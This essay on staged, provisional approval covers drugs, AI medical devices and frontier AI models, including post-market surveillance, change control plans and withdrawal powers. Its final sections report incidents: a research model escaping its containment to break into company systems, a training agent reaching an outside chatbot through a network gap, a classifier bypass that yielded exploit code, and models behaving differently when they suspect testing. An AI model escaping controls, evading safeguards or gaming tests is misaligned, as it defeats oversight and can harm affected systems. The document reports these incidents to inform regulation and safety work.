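Under the usual system, thousands of patients start a new medicine soon after approval, and most of them add little to what doctors know about it. In an adaptive scheme, fewer people would take it at first, but many more of them would contribute evidence. This resembles the small steps of confidence bootstrapping. But the scheme only works if doctors prescribe the medicine just to the initial group, and their usual freedom to prescribe off-label would defeat it. Eichler and colleagues recognised that regulators or insurers might have to restrict prescribing.

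The EMA tested the idea from 2014 to 2016 under the name "adaptive pathways". Companies submitted 62 proposals, and the agency chose 18 for detailed discussion with patients and the bodies that assess whether treatments are worth their cost. The agency used the pilot to explore development plans, not to license medicines.

*'Adaptive pathways' to drug authorisation* (Davis, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) argued that earlier approval would expose patients to less effective and more harmful drugs, that companies often fail to finish the studies they promise, and that regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug once patients rely on it. It also objected to replacing trials with "real-world" data from routine care, where patients who take a drug may differ in other ways from those who do not.

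The EMA replied that it was using existing legal routes and had not lowered its standards. But it acknowledged in its final report that many companies had been vague about how they would use real-world data. This supports the critics on the most important point, since the scheme's main advantage was supposed to be better evidence after approval. The later record on confirmatory trials also supports them, but it is a weaker argument against starting with a small group, which would have limited the number of people exposed to drugs like aducanumab.

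### Learner plates for medical AI

The UK is now considering a similar approach for AI. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. A year later, after hearing from more than 12,000 people, the commission made 44 recommendations. One was that the MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the "L-plates" that British learner drivers display. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe and effective in practice. The MHRA could then grant it fuller authorisation.

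According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the proposed pathway has three main conditions:

- The developer works with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.
- Extra risk controls apply during the early period.
- The developer and provider gather the evidence needed for full authorisation.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed the role of hospitals in March. Its *Summary minutes* (2026) define AI readiness as having the digital systems, governance, risk management and skills to use AI safely and effectively. One proposal was to accredit providers in tiers, so that those with high readiness could offer new systems earlier. The chair stressed that this was a topic for discussion and not yet under active development.

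Commissioners had reservations and wanted clear definitions of "AI readiness" and "novel" systems, incentives for hospitals to move up the tiers, and stronger monitoring after release. They said manufacturers should still have to show that their systems are safe and improve patients' outcomes, even when hospitals are accredited. For systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, they suggested copying the way the health service assesses its staff. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports that such a system would have to prove itself over time before taking on more complex work.

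Good results in well-prepared hospitals may not carry over to others. If staff in an AI-ready hospital catch 90% of a system's mistakes and staff in an ordinary one catch 60%, four times as many mistakes will reach patients in the ordinary hospital. The MHRA could add some less prepared hospitals before full authorisation, or limit full authorisation to hospitals that meet the AI-ready standard. The second option might leave patients elsewhere without a useful tool. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a health charity that supported the commission's research, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to introduce and monitor AI at the scale needed.

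Confirmatory studies can be quicker for AI than for drugs, because a hospital can often check a diagnosis within days or weeks. But developers also replace AI products much faster. If a study took 3.6 years, the version it tested might no longer be in use by the end. The evidence therefore has to be updated when the product changes, or the permission has to apply to a particular version.

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. But on staged authorisation, MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises only to explore new pathways, and leaves the timetable and the division of responsibilities to a plan due by spring 2027. The details that determined how well accelerated approval worked are still undecided, including how much evidence a developer must supply, the deadline for supplying it, and whether permission ends automatically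 if the developer misses that deadline.

In a pilot programme for innovative devices, the MHRA could issue an Unmet Clinical Need Authorisation. MHRA (2025) describes this as controlled patient access to technology that has not been through a full conformity assessment, the usual check against device rules. The agency said in July 2025 that it intended to develop a wider early access service.

### Regulatory sandboxes

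Some regulatory sandboxes let the public use the product, as Utah's does. Others mainly help the regulator learn how its rules work.

The MHRA's AI Airlock is of the latter kind. Since 2024 it has brought together regulators, developers and health service staff to see how AI medical devices fare under existing regulation, according to the agency's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). Taking part does not authorise a company to sell its device. The pilot began with five products and examined false statements generated by language models, how to explain a model's output to doctors, testing with artificial data, and monitoring after release.

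The second phase, reported in June 2026, partly concerned updates. In *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, Templeman-Coleman (2026) describes how an NHS England team designed updates to a language-model tool in advance and held scenario-based workshops on how regulation could allow more frequent changes. These exercises also exposed a gap in the law. Developers can agree some future changes with a regulator beforehand in a change control plan, but MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that UK device regulations do not yet formally provide for such plans.

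These are useful findings about regulation, but workshops with a few products cannot show whether patients are safer. The third phase, which has three years of funding, may come closer to answering that question because it will use real products to study how to monitor AI devices after release. Applications opened on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November.

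The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may run jointly with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it by a year. In a sandbox, a developer and the national authority agree on a plan for building and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan can include supervised tests in real conditions. If the authority finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce, it can suspend the tests or end them permanently.

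Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not face administrative fines for breaking the Act during the tests, but they remain liable for any harm to other people. Medical device law still applies, so an AI diagnostic tool would need to meet the rules for clinical studies before researchers tried it on patients.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes a report on what the developer did and learned. The bodies that check products before sale must take the report into account, which can speed up their assessment, but the developer must still pass the full assessment. The European sandbox adds evidence before approval, while the UK's proposed staged authorisation would allow use in patient care before the evidence is complete. The UK proposal could bring benefits sooner and would produce evidence from ordinary care, but it depends far more on the regulator's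 willingness to end an authorisation when the evidence is late or disappointing.

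## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

A regulator can end an authorisation in good time only if it learns that the product is doing worse than expected. Post-market surveillance is the repeated process of collecting safety data once a product is in use, comparing them with what the approval assumed, and acting on any difference. Provisional approval is defensible only if all three steps work, because the regulator has accepted a risk on the understanding that it will find and correct its mistakes.

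With the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator identified the risk but withdrew the aircraft too late. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a fault in the aircraft's new flight-control software. In October 2018 a Lion Air crew lost control after such a fault, and 189 people died. According to a US House of Representatives committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later.

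### Incident reports and active surveillance

Most surveillance is passive, meaning the regulator waits for doctors, users and companies to report problems. This is cheap, covers everyone who uses the product, and can reveal harms that nobody was looking for. In 1999, US health officials suspended use of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine for babies, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage. Passive reporting worked in this case because the condition was severe and unusual, and appeared soon after vaccination.

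Most harms go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions were never reported. The median was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Miller and colleagues (2020) estimated that the US vaccine reporting system received between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. Congressional auditors found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA.

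The share of harms that people report can change from year to year, so regulators cannot reliably compare one year's reports with the next. For example, news coverage can produce a surge of reports about a product that has not become more dangerous.

Figures for medical AI are harder to find. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* describes a UK call for evidence in which respondents complained of under-reporting and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting side effects and device problems. When AI diagnostic software misses a tumour, the result looks like any other clear scan, so the doctor doesn't know there is anything to report.

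In active surveillance, researchers search the records of everyone who used the product. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink has done this since 1990 with the health records of millions of people. Its records include the number of people vaccinated as well as the harms, so researchers can calculate a rate, which they cannot do from incident reports alone. But researchers have to specify which harms to look for, and hospitals have to record them. In December 2025, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed oversight after release, and one of its four topics was whether healthcare providers are able to do this monitoring.

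### Leading indicators

Leading indicators, such as near misses, give warning before anyone is hurt. A near miss might be hard braking that narrowly avoids a crash. Like minor crashes, near misses are common enough to reveal a change sooner than injuries do. But they are surrogate endpoints. A software update could reduce hard braking by making the car react less, which would improve the indicator while making the car more dangerous.

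The other kind is a broken assumption. If an audit finds that nurses on the insulin pump's ward check blood sugar every two hours instead of every hour, the safety argument has failed, even if no patient has been harmed. For this reason, UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, calls for indicators tied to individual claims in the safety case. A sudden change in use can also be a sign that an assumption no longer holds. When sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic, for example, hospitals had reason to check the software without waiting to count missed cases.

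### When to raise an alarm

Regulators want to check the data often, but each check is another chance for a false alarm, as with monthly crash triggers for staged permits. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every event.

Suppose the approval of a driverless car assumed one injury crash per million miles, and the regulator wants an alarm if the true rate is three. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is one, and a 10% chance of missing the problem if the rate is three. After k crashes in m million miles, the data are 3ᵏ × e^(−2m) times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The test uses the logarithm of that ratio as its score:

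S = k × ln(3) − 2m

Each crash adds about 1.1 to the score, and each million miles subtracts 2. The error rates determine the two stopping points:

- The regulator raises the alarm if S reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89.
- It accepts the assumed rate if S falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25.

Seven crashes in two million miles give a score of 3.69, which triggers the alarm, while six give 2.59, which does not. With no crashes, the score reaches the lower limit after about 1.1 million miles. Monitoring continues while the score is between the two limits.

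| Miles driven | Alarm at this many crashes or more | Assumed rate accepted at this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 4 | Too early |
| 1 million | 5 | Too early |
| 2 million | 7 | 1 |
| 3 million | 9 | 3 |
| 5 million | 12 | 7 |

The test takes about two million miles on average, whether the true rate is one or three. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take nearly four million. Waymo's fleet drives two million miles in a few days, but a pilot program with ten cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need four years.

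A car can pass the test even if it crashes more often than assumed. The regulator designed the test to detect a rate of three crashes per million miles, so a car with two, twice the assumed rate, has a roughly even chance of passing. Under-reporting is a bigger problem, because if only a third of crashes reach the regulator, a car with three per million miles appears to have one and passes about 95% of the time.

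Vaccine researchers rarely know in advance how large an increase to look for. Kulldorff and colleagues (2011), in *A Maximized Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, therefore compare the expected rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If k is the number of events observed and E the number expected, the score is

S = k × ln(k / E) − (k − E)

whenever k is greater than E, and zero otherwise. The test never accepts the assumed rate early. It runs until an alarm or until a limit that the researchers set beforehand. If they plan to stop when they would have expected ten events, an alarm at 3.47 keeps the overall chance of a false one at 5%. Seven crashes when the regulator expected two give a score of 3.77, so this test would also raise the alarm in the example.

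The Vaccine Safety Datalink has used this method for weekly checks, which raised an alarm about fever-related seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Klein and colleagues (2010) confirmed the problem and estimated one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. But nine of the system's first ten alarms turned out to be spurious, according to *Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (Yih and colleagues, 2011). Some came from coding errors or poor comparison groups, which the 5% figure does not cover. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and to limit use in the meantime if the possible harm is severe.

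### Products that change after approval

The crash count in the example applies to one version of the software. If the fleet drives a million miles a month and the developer updates the software monthly, a typical test will not finish before the version changes. Combining versions, as Waymo's published figures do, gives more data but can hide a bad update. Developers can reduce the problem by recording the software version with every incident and sending each update to a small part of the fleet first.

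Medical device law has a similar difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally need a new application, which discourages developers from fixing or improving AI software. In 2019 the FDA proposed change control plans as a remedy, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The developer describes future changes in its original application and, once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, can make them without applying again.

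The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will occur, and whether they will reach every device or only certain sites.
- The modification protocol states how the developer will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
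- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the developer will control the risks.

A plan can cover better performance, new sources of the same kind of data, or improvements for a particular group of patients within the approved population. It cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA's examples show where the line falls:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
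|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict emergencies before they begin |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | More smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Finding more misplaced tubes | Also looking for collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

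The ventilator example matters most for safety. The FDA had agreed to both the change and a particular way of checking it. A developer who could choose a new check after seeing the results could make almost any update look acceptable. Significant departures from the plan generally put the device in breach of the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

Plans can also prevent the gradual decline in performance that results when a developer compares each version only with the previous one. In the intensive-care example, the monitor must detect nearly as many emergencies as the original device did, however many times it has been updated. A real update to the lung-disease software Fibresolve used both kinds of comparison. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for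 overall accuracy, but the developer compared its results for patient subgroups with those of the prior version. If later updates follow the same method, overall accuracy must still meet the original targets, but accuracy for a subgroup could decline slightly with each update.

Few devices have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study that found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The second study counted far fewer devices per year, which probably explains much of the difference. The first study's researchers could not identify why more companies don't have plans. One likely reason is that a company must know its future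 changes well enough to specify tests for them. Public documents for 28% of the plans also left out at least one of four basic elements, such as how the company would notify users, so hospitals may not know what to expect.

The FDA accepts that some devices may update automatically, and recommends firm limits on how far they can change. It offers less guidance on devices built on generative AI, and in August FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to monitor them after release. The 2025 edition of its guidance on change control plans is still current.

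### Change control in the UK and EU

Britain's draft medical device regulations would let a manufacturer make planned software changes without full recertification if an approved body (an organisation that certifies devices) had accepted the plan, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. In October 2026 the MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices, but it does not appear to have done so as of 5 December.

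A workshop the agency held in February shows what the guidance will have to settle. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, records strong agreement that many minor updates can add up to a different product, but participants could not say when this should trigger a new assessment. They also thought that a plan should exclude any change whose effects the developer cannot monitor. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude many changes to tools built on another company's language model, because that company may alter the model without the toolmaker noticing.

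The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that the developer defined during the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. If "retraining on new data" is detailed enough, the exemption could cover almost any change.

### Powers to withdraw a product

When monitoring finds a serious problem, the regulator can require a warning, narrow the permitted use, stop new sales or remove products already in use. In the United States, the FDA can order a recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and NHTSA can order a recall of defective cars after an investigation. Companies start most recalls themselves, partly because they know the regulator could force them to.

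Agencies can suspend a product in an emergency but rarely do. In August 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the weedkiller DCPA because exposure during pregnancy could harm the baby's thyroid. It was the agency's first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. The EPA had demanded more data in 2013, and the manufacturer did not submit the crucial thyroid study until 2022.

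Withdrawing a technology requires a practical way to stop its use as well as the legal power to end permission. A developer can switch off connected software, disable one function or restore an earlier version within hours, if it built in the means to do so and kept the earlier version working. Recalling physical products takes longer because the company has to find every owner. Nobody can recall an AI model's weights once the developer has published them.

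Withdrawal is hardest when people depend on the product. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road at once because passengers had other ways to travel. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines and ventilators because their soundproofing foam could break down and patients could inhale the particles. The FDA told people on ventilators not to stop using them before speaking to a doctor, since losing the machine could be more dangerous than the foam. Many users of other breathing machines waited months or years for a replacement. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported in 2023 that Philips had held back thousands of complaints about the foam over 11 years while selling many more of the machines.

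Suppose a faulty type of machine causes ten deaths a month, but withdrawing all the machines before replacements arrive would cause 50 deaths. The regulator should leave the machines in use and speed up the replacements, because each month saved prevents ten deaths. If spare machines had been available from the start, the regulator could have withdrawn the faulty ones immediately. Regulators can keep immediate withdrawal possible by requiring a backup, or by limiting how many users rely on one product while its approval is provisional.

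Companies also have the right to contest a withdrawal, as the maker of Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, did. This right protects companies from mistaken or arbitrary decisions, but it often means that a regulator needs stronger evidence to remove a product than to approve it. Authorisations that expire automatically, such as the EU's conditional authorisations for medicines, reduce this problem.

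### Conditional pesticide registration

US pesticide law shows what can happen when nobody keeps track of the conditions attached to an approval. Since 1978 the EPA has been able to register a pesticide before it has all the required data. For a new active ingredient, the agency must find that the company has not had enough time to produce the data, that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm, and that use is in the public interest. The company must then supply the missing studies by a deadline.

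The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the scheme in *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013) and found that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had submitted the data on time. Nobody knew how often the agency had received and reviewed the promised studies, so a pesticide could stay on the market for years without them.

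The EPA did not know how many conditional registrations it had. Its database did not let staff change a product's status once the company had met the conditions, and staff had also labeled products "conditional" when they only needed a change to their packaging text. The official count was therefore too high, and the auditors could not use it to work out how many companies were late. Officials also had no list of what each company still had to do, so they had no routine way to notice a missed deadline.

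A regulator may receive the study it required and still not know whether a product is safe. In 2003 the EPA conditionally registered clothianidin, an insecticide for treating seeds, and required a field study of its effects on honeybees. The agency initially accepted the study, and in April 2010 it made the registration unconditional. That November, its scientists concluded that the study had serious deficiencies and that another was necessary. By then, farmers were using clothianidin widely on maize.

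The EPA set firmer terms for flubendiamide, another insecticide, in 2008. The manufacturers agreed in advance to request cancellation if the agency concluded that the product posed an unreasonable risk to the environment. In January 2016 the EPA concluded that it did, because it endangered small freshwater animals, and asked the manufacturers to keep the agreement. Bayer refused, but the dispute was mainly about whether the condition was binding, and the agency's appeals board upheld the cancellation in July, six months after the request. Farmers could still use the stocks they had already bought.

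## General-purpose AI models

A pesticide's label lists the crops farmers may use it on. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, because people think of new uses after its release. A developer can still release a model in steps, but can't define the steps by use.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations, so it published a small version first and larger ones, with more weights, over the next nine months.

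| Date in 2019 | Largest version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the model's text and whether software could detect it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that a detector identified text from the largest version about 95% of the time. OpenAI said that November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

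OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not stop others from publishing similar models. In August 2019, two graduate students released a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI therefore achieved little by withholding its largest model for another three months. It also could not undo a release. If the May version had proved harmful, OpenAI could have held back the August version, but it could not have recovered the copies people had already downloaded.

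When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on computers it controlled and let people use the model over the internet. OpenAI could then block a type of request, cut off a user or withdraw the model. The most restrictive releases today work the same way.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. They dispute the idea that a model itself can be safe or unsafe, which developers seem to assume when they test models for dangerous behaviour before release.

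Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline, while the harmful part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary business ones. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part later.

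Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where the harm would happen. Email scanners, for instance, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They would use tests of a model mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and would judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

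Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional assessment of a system in its context of use, such as a car on particular roads. "Upstream" safety covers concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues against ruling out either kind of safeguard. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the product or setting around it, and which is best needs to be worked out case by case.

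The strongest reason for acting on the model is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any public release. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them, or 100 people, would carry out a serious cyberattack if the model helped them. A study of typical use would probably miss these people, and the developer does not know who they are. The developer does not need to identify them if the model lacks the ability to help.

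This reason has become more persuasive since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly available models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement no longer holds for models this capable, although they had recommended testing for this sort of automated attack.

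That July, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model had no public users, and OpenAI had set up the test to contain it, so its abilities mattered even in a context designed to prevent harm. But the context mattered too, because the model got out through an internal service for software packages that OpenAI could have isolated better.

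Upstream tests estimate the worst a model could do, while downstream assessment establishes whether it is good enough for a particular job. Neither can replace the other. For example, a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon may still give bad advice about sepsis.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic varies access to its models' capabilities by subject and by user. On 9 November 2026 it released two versions of one underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions in those areas.

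The safeguards depend on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead, so the system keeps working with reduced functions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the replacement is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology in most of the company's applications.

Classifiers face the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Anthropic therefore has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

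At that rate, the classifiers would raise many false alarms even if they caught every attacker. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at harm, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including every harmful one. Only one flagged session in 500 would then be harmful. The other 499 users would lose little if the weaker model could do the job, but a company's security team might lose a great deal. The verification programmes help by supplying some of the missing context about who is asking and why.

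Anthropic also keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some business customers have an alternative. An investigator who can see a series of requests has more evidence than a classifier judging a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument for models that stay on the developer's computers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June tested how well a developer can withdraw a model. Anthropic had at first allowed only a handful of organisations to use a model of this class, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version followed less than three months later. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release.

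Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government's order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) also reports this.

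Few physical products could be recalled this fast. But the controls were crude, because the only way to exclude some users at short notice was to exclude all of them, including the cybersecurity teams that used Mythos 5 for defence.

The suspension may also have prevented very little. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but the comparison is the right one because attackers could have used those other models during the suspension. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but produces more false alarms during ordinary programming.

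Neither side had an agreed scale for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

A staged permit could use a scale like this to decide when to act. The government and the developer would agree beforehand which score justifies a new safeguard and which justifies suspension.

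### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI stages a model's release by where it operates and who can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the procedure. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the stages as follows, where "alignment" means training a model to act as its developer intends:

| Stage | Setting | Main protection |
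|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations everywhere | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it to the public. It relies on containment during research because it believes nobody can yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk, since the model can then affect the company's own systems. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Before public release, it runs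 more tests and reviews any warnings that arose during staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

An incident on 20 September shows how the first stage works. An AI agent in training found a gap in how its isolated environment looked up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control system fails. Any future long delay would therefore probably come from people deciding whether to give the order.

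The last step of a staged release is by far the largest. Suppose 5,000 employees use a model for a month without a serious incident, and the company then releases it to 50 million people, who use it 10,000 times as much in the following month. In the confidence bootstrapping example, a clean record raises the chance of avoiding a serious incident over that much further use by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Employees are also unlikely to attack the model the way some members of the public will. Staff use can reveal common faults, but the company needs mostly other evidence to justify public release.

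Tests provide much of the evidence about a model's safety, but models often recognise that they may be in a test, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they would be for a car or a drug.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run for the most advanced models that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases, which would connect its evidence, but acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Requiring the documents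 before training continues is an improvement on most published AI safety cases, which start from a finished model. It would also cover incidents like the one in July, which happened before any release.

The company that develops a model makes the final decision about releasing it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This division of work is sensible, but everyone involved belongs to the organisation that profits from the release.

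### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies now give outsiders internal access to check their work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports.

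A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and how to settle disputes.

Having assessors work inside AI companies should solve some of the problems that hampered the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Those reviewers could not establish what "internal deployment" meant, which an assessor inside the company could simply ask. However, these assessors are there at the companies' invitation and, unlike bank examiners, don't work for a regulator with legal powers. If an assessor thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees, the assessor can publish that opinion, but the company still decides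 whether to release the model.

### Licensing and affirmative safety

A licensing system would give that decision to a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and obtain a government licence based at least partly on the results. They see four reasons why a simple copy of drug approval would fit the most advanced AI models badly:

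- The product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, but a model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools.
- Regulators may know too little about the possible harms to decide which experiments to require.
- The risks can spread. A drug mainly harms the person who takes it, while people who never used a model can suffer from an attack that it made possible.
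- Several organisations share responsibility, including the developer, the company that runs the model and the businesses that build products on it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject licensing, and they expect some of these problems to ease as testing improves and regulators learn from other AI rules. The first problem may be the easiest to solve, because a licence could cover a model together with specified tools and safeguards, and a change control plan could deal with updates. The second is harder because regulators cannot count catastrophes in a trial the way they count heart attacks in a trial of a heart medicine. They have to use capability tests instead, which are surrogate endpoints with very little history to show how well they predict harm.

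Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposals fail to face the realities of building powerful AI safely. A licence required only for sale can also come too late. It would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI did not intend to sell that model. The licence would have to cover training and internal use as well.

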